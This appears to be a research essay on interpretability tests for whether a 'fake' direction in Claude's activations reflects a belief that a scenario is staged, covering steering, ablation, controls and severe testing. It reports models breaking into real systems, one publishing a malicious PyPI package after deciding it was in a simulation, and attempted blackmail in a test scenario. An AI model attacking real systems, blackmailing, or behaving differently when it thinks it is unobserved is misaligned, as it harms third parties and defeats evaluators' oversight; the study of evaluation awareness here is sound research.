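Neither experiment was designed to find out what the "fake" direction represents in a staged scenario. At least three explanations are possible. The direction may respond to text statistics, meaning wording that often accompanies fakes or makes the word "fake" likely to appear later. It may represent a general idea of fiction, which the model uses without forming any belief about its own situation. Or it may be part of a belief that this particular situation is staged. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

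| Test | Text statistics | Idea of fiction | Belief that this is staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melodramatic emails, with good evidence that they are real | "Fake" is strong | Weak | Weak |
| A novel that a real user wants edited | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| A test made of genuine documents, with one clue that it is a test | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Adding the direction to a real task | More words like "fake" | The model treats people as characters | The model acts as it does when told it is in a test |
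| Asking whether a message will reach anyone | No consistent change | Answers from within the story | "No" |
| Good evidence that nobody is testing the model | No change | Little change | "Fake" weakens and behaviour changes to match |

A belief depends on the evidence the model has, and a perfect imitation of real work contains no evidence that it is fake. A weak "fake" signal in response to such an imitation would therefore not count against the belief explanation.

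### Real tasks that look like tests

Researchers need real tasks that look odd and tests that look ordinary to run the first three comparisons. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses records of the institute's own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These records help separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the software environment around it. According to the case study, some suspicion may be unavoidable because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real life.

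Artificial examples need careful checking. When Devbunova had a language model rewrite real requests as benchmark questions, some of the rewrites accidentally included answers. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before she removed the answers, and 94% or 95% afterward.

Some of the most useful cases arose by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The evaluation's prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, so "this is fake" would have been a consequential mistake.

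InternetUA's *Небезпечний збій у ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the first three incidents that Anthropic disclosed, describes how the models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the server it had reached as real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. An unreleased research model stopped when it identified its target as real.

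If the "fake" feature is part of a belief, it should have weakened in Opus 4.7 and the research model as evidence came in that the target was real, but stayed strong in Mythos 5. If it only reflects the wording of the prompt, it should have stayed about the same in all three. The comparison would be imperfect, since the models differ in other ways and the prompt mentions a simulation. Inferring the belief from behaviour alone would also be risky, because Opus 4.7 attacked a system it apparently knew was real.

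Ferreira da Silva found another case while using Claude Opus 4.8 to review the Mythos transcript. Opus accepted a false claim Mythos had made about a security certificate, and didn't treat the incident as real until it had searched the web. Ferreira da Silva suggests looking for an internal state that causes this kind of motivated reasoning and weakening it. Researchers could also check whether the "fake" feature weakened after the search, when Opus changed its position.

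### Adding "fake" to a real task

If "fake" is part of a belief, adding the "fake" direction to the model's activations during a real task should make the model act as if the task were staged. A model that thinks it is being tested might become more careful or more careless, so researchers can first tell it that a task is a test and record how its behavior changes. Adding the direction should then produce the same changes, including ones unrelated to using the word "fake".

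Steering experiments should add the direction at a strength that occurs naturally. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, which assesses the evidence for SAE features, objects that they often use 5 to 10 times the typical activity.

Even a successful intervention at normal strength can mislead. Makelov and colleagues, cited in *Position* (2026), showed that changing a direction can alter behaviour that doesn't normally depend on that direction.

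Changing an activation along a direction can affect a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use the information that the direction detects. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 2 on staged text and 0 on genuine text, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both, but later layers would react if it changed. A direction pointing equally along both numbers separates staged from genuine text perfectly. Moving a genuine text's activation along this direction until its reading matches the staged level changes the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and later layers react to the second number. Copying the whole staged activation, (2, 0), into the genuine run would reveal the problem, because it would have no effect.

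Failed experiments are also hard to interpret. Nanda expects ablating a J-lens direction to remove only part of the concept. Steering more strongly against the direction may remove more of the concept, but it also amplifies any error in the direction.

### What is fake, and what follows from that

"The emails are fake", "the user is lying" and "I am faking" can each be true without the others. An honest user may ask about a forged invoice. A user may lie about having written genuine emails. An honest user may also ask the model to write a fake customer review. Combining the three conditions in every possible way gives eight kinds of prompt.

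If "fake" is equally strong whenever at least one of the conditions holds, we can't tell from the word alone which one the model has registered. The model might still distinguish them by where "fake" appears in the text. If so, removing "fake" over the invoice should make the model trust the invoice more without making it more willing to write the review. Removing it at the start of the model's reply might make the model more willing to write the review without making it trust the invoice more.

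A belief should also have consequences that the researcher didn't build into the prompt. A model that believes the emails are staged should conclude that the executive doesn't exist, that a reply will reach nobody, and that the shutdown deadline is harmless. Researchers can ask the model about these things without mentioning a test, then replace its internal "fake" feature with a "genuine" one and see whether the answers change together.

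*Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores such predictions by turning explanations of a model's behaviour into yes-or-no claims about what would happen under some change, then running the changed version. For the blackmail scenario, one group could predict Claude's behaviour from the transcript alone and another from the transcript and the readout. If the second group's predictions were no better, the readout would be adding little to the explanation.

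The paper's main evaluations use 30 responses to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. If the rate is near 50%, comparing two groups of 30 can reliably detect only differences larger than about 25 percentage points. Detecting a change as small as the 7-point rise in attempted blackmail would need a much larger experiment.

Researchers could also test whether "fake" affects behaviour and reports by the same route, which bears on Butlin and colleagues' question of a unified stream. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the attention heads that specialise in carrying J-space content between tokens, the rate at which Claude reported an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads didn't lower it. If the specialised heads also carried the effect of "fake" from the emails to Claude's decision, "fake" would look more like shared information than a reflex specific to one kind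 of scenario.

Evidence that the scenario isn't staged should avoid the word "fake", since even a denial can put that word in the readout. For example, the model could look up the company and find years of independent news coverage. A user's assurance that the emails are real should weaken "fake" less, because a tester could easily write that too. If both weakened it equally, the feature would be responding to reassurance more than to evidence.

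### Controls

The blackmail ablation should be compared with ablations of other 28-word sets. Some sets should be random, and others should cover related ideas, such as one set about novels and acting and another about exams and benchmarks. The random words should be about as common as the originals, since token frequency may affect the lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* investigates this possibility after finding that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. GPT-2 is a small, old model, so this result is weak evidence about Claude, but matching words for frequency is an easy precaution.

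With 20 random sets, the original set would have a 1 in 21 chance of producing the largest effect by luck. The sets of related words would help show whether the effect comes from ideas about fiction or about testing.

Another control would test whether the ablation worked only by keeping Claude from writing certain words. Nanda calls this the "boring hypothesis" and suspects that removing the words from the output vocabulary would also make Claude mention tests much less often. Researchers could ban the 28 words from the output while leaving the activations unchanged. They would have to check that Claude wasn't expressing the same idea in other words. If Claude then attempted blackmail as often as it did under the ablation, the internal directions might matter only because they lead to written remarks.

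Several methods should also agree on what a model's activations contain. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes a way to compare methods by injecting a known concept. The NLA identified the concept and had no false positives in four control conditions, including random vectors and mislabelled concepts. The model itself named only concepts injected into the J-space, whereas the NLA could also identify concepts injected outside it. The injections were artificial, and Viswanath suggests testing natural cases next, including evaluation awareness.

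### Frameworks for judging the evidence

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends testing whether a component is necessary, sufficient and specific for a behaviour, how much of the behaviour it explains, and whether the result survives paraphrasing and new random seeds. For "fake", ablating the direction tests necessity, adding it to a real task tests sufficiency, and the related words test specificity.

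Mechanistic Validity applies stricter standards and places SAE features as a class in its lowest two categories, "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive". It argues that the usual evidence for a label is circular, because researchers base the label on the passages that activate the feature most and then cite those passages as evidence for it. It recommends testing a "deception" feature on sarcasm, fiction and hypotheticals, and checking whether separately trained SAEs find the same feature. These are good tests, though the rating of the whole class is less informative about individual features that researchers have tested well. None of the criteria concerns whether a feature's activity could be mistaken, so meeting them all wouldn't establish that "fake" is a representation in the sense used here.

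Researchers should also decide in advance what would count as failure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, in which a claim gains support by passing a test it would probably have failed if it were wrong. Checking whether "fake" appears over melodramatic emails isn't a severe test of the belief explanation, since all three explanations allow it to appear there. It would be much more severe to check whether "fake" appears in an evaluation made of genuine documents.

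*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that researchers should set numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that they can't quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. A team studying a "fake" feature could choose the words, layers, strength and smallest meaningful effect in advance. If the signal tracked fiction but not staging, the team would have to report that the belief explanation had failed, even if the result was interesting for another reason.

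### The same tests for "ERROR"

Code is easier to work with, because researchers can run it and often know whether it is correct. They can also test the same code where it is correct and where it is a mistake. Suppose a function returns every item in a list except the first. This is a bug if the user asked for the whole list, but correct if the user asked to skip a header row. If "ERROR" appears only in the first case, the code's wording can't explain it. It is also unlikely to be a prediction of an error message, since this bug doesn't raise one.

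A false cue would be the comment "BUG: fix this" above correct code. If the model trusts the comment, "ERROR" should appear and the model should recommend a fix. If it then runs the code and gets the right output, both should go away.

If the "ERROR" direction represents a thought, adding it while the model reviews correct code should make the model doubt the code, and removing it while the model reviews buggy code should make the model more likely to approve. The model should also draw conclusions that fit, such as predicting that a relevant test will fail. To separate "this code is wrong" from "I have made a mistake", researchers can vary whether the model or the user wrote the code.

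Dehaene and Naccache propose a test from consciousness research that could be adapted here. A subject hears or sees a sequence such as AAAAB many times. The final B breaks the local pattern but fits the rule for the whole sequence, so AAAAA becomes the violation. If "ERROR" appeared at the final A of AAAAA, it would reflect the larger rule. This would be weaker evidence of awareness in a language model than in a person, because the model can attend to all the earlier sequences when it predicts the next item.

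### Disputes that would remain

People would disagree about some results because they define thought differently. Suppose a model behaves in every test as if it believes the emails are staged, but researchers find no single direction responsible. Someone who defines belief by behaviour would say that the model believes it. Someone who thinks belief requires something inside the model that marks statements as true would disagree. If "fake" turned out to be a general idea of fiction that Claude uses in many tasks, it would be reasonable to say that the word is on Claude's mind, though Claude would not have noticed that it is being tested.

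Even if a feature passed every test, people who think that belief requires conscious experience, or that a model's words have no meaning, would still have their original reasons for doubt. A sceptic could also describe each success as a disposition to produce certain text, since producing text is all a language model does. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a warning by Leavitt and Morcos against explanations that merely redescribe behaviour and can't be refuted. That warning applies both to the sceptic and to anyone who calls every readout a thought. If neither can name a result that would change their mind, they disagree about how to use the word "thought", and more experiments on Claude won't settle that.
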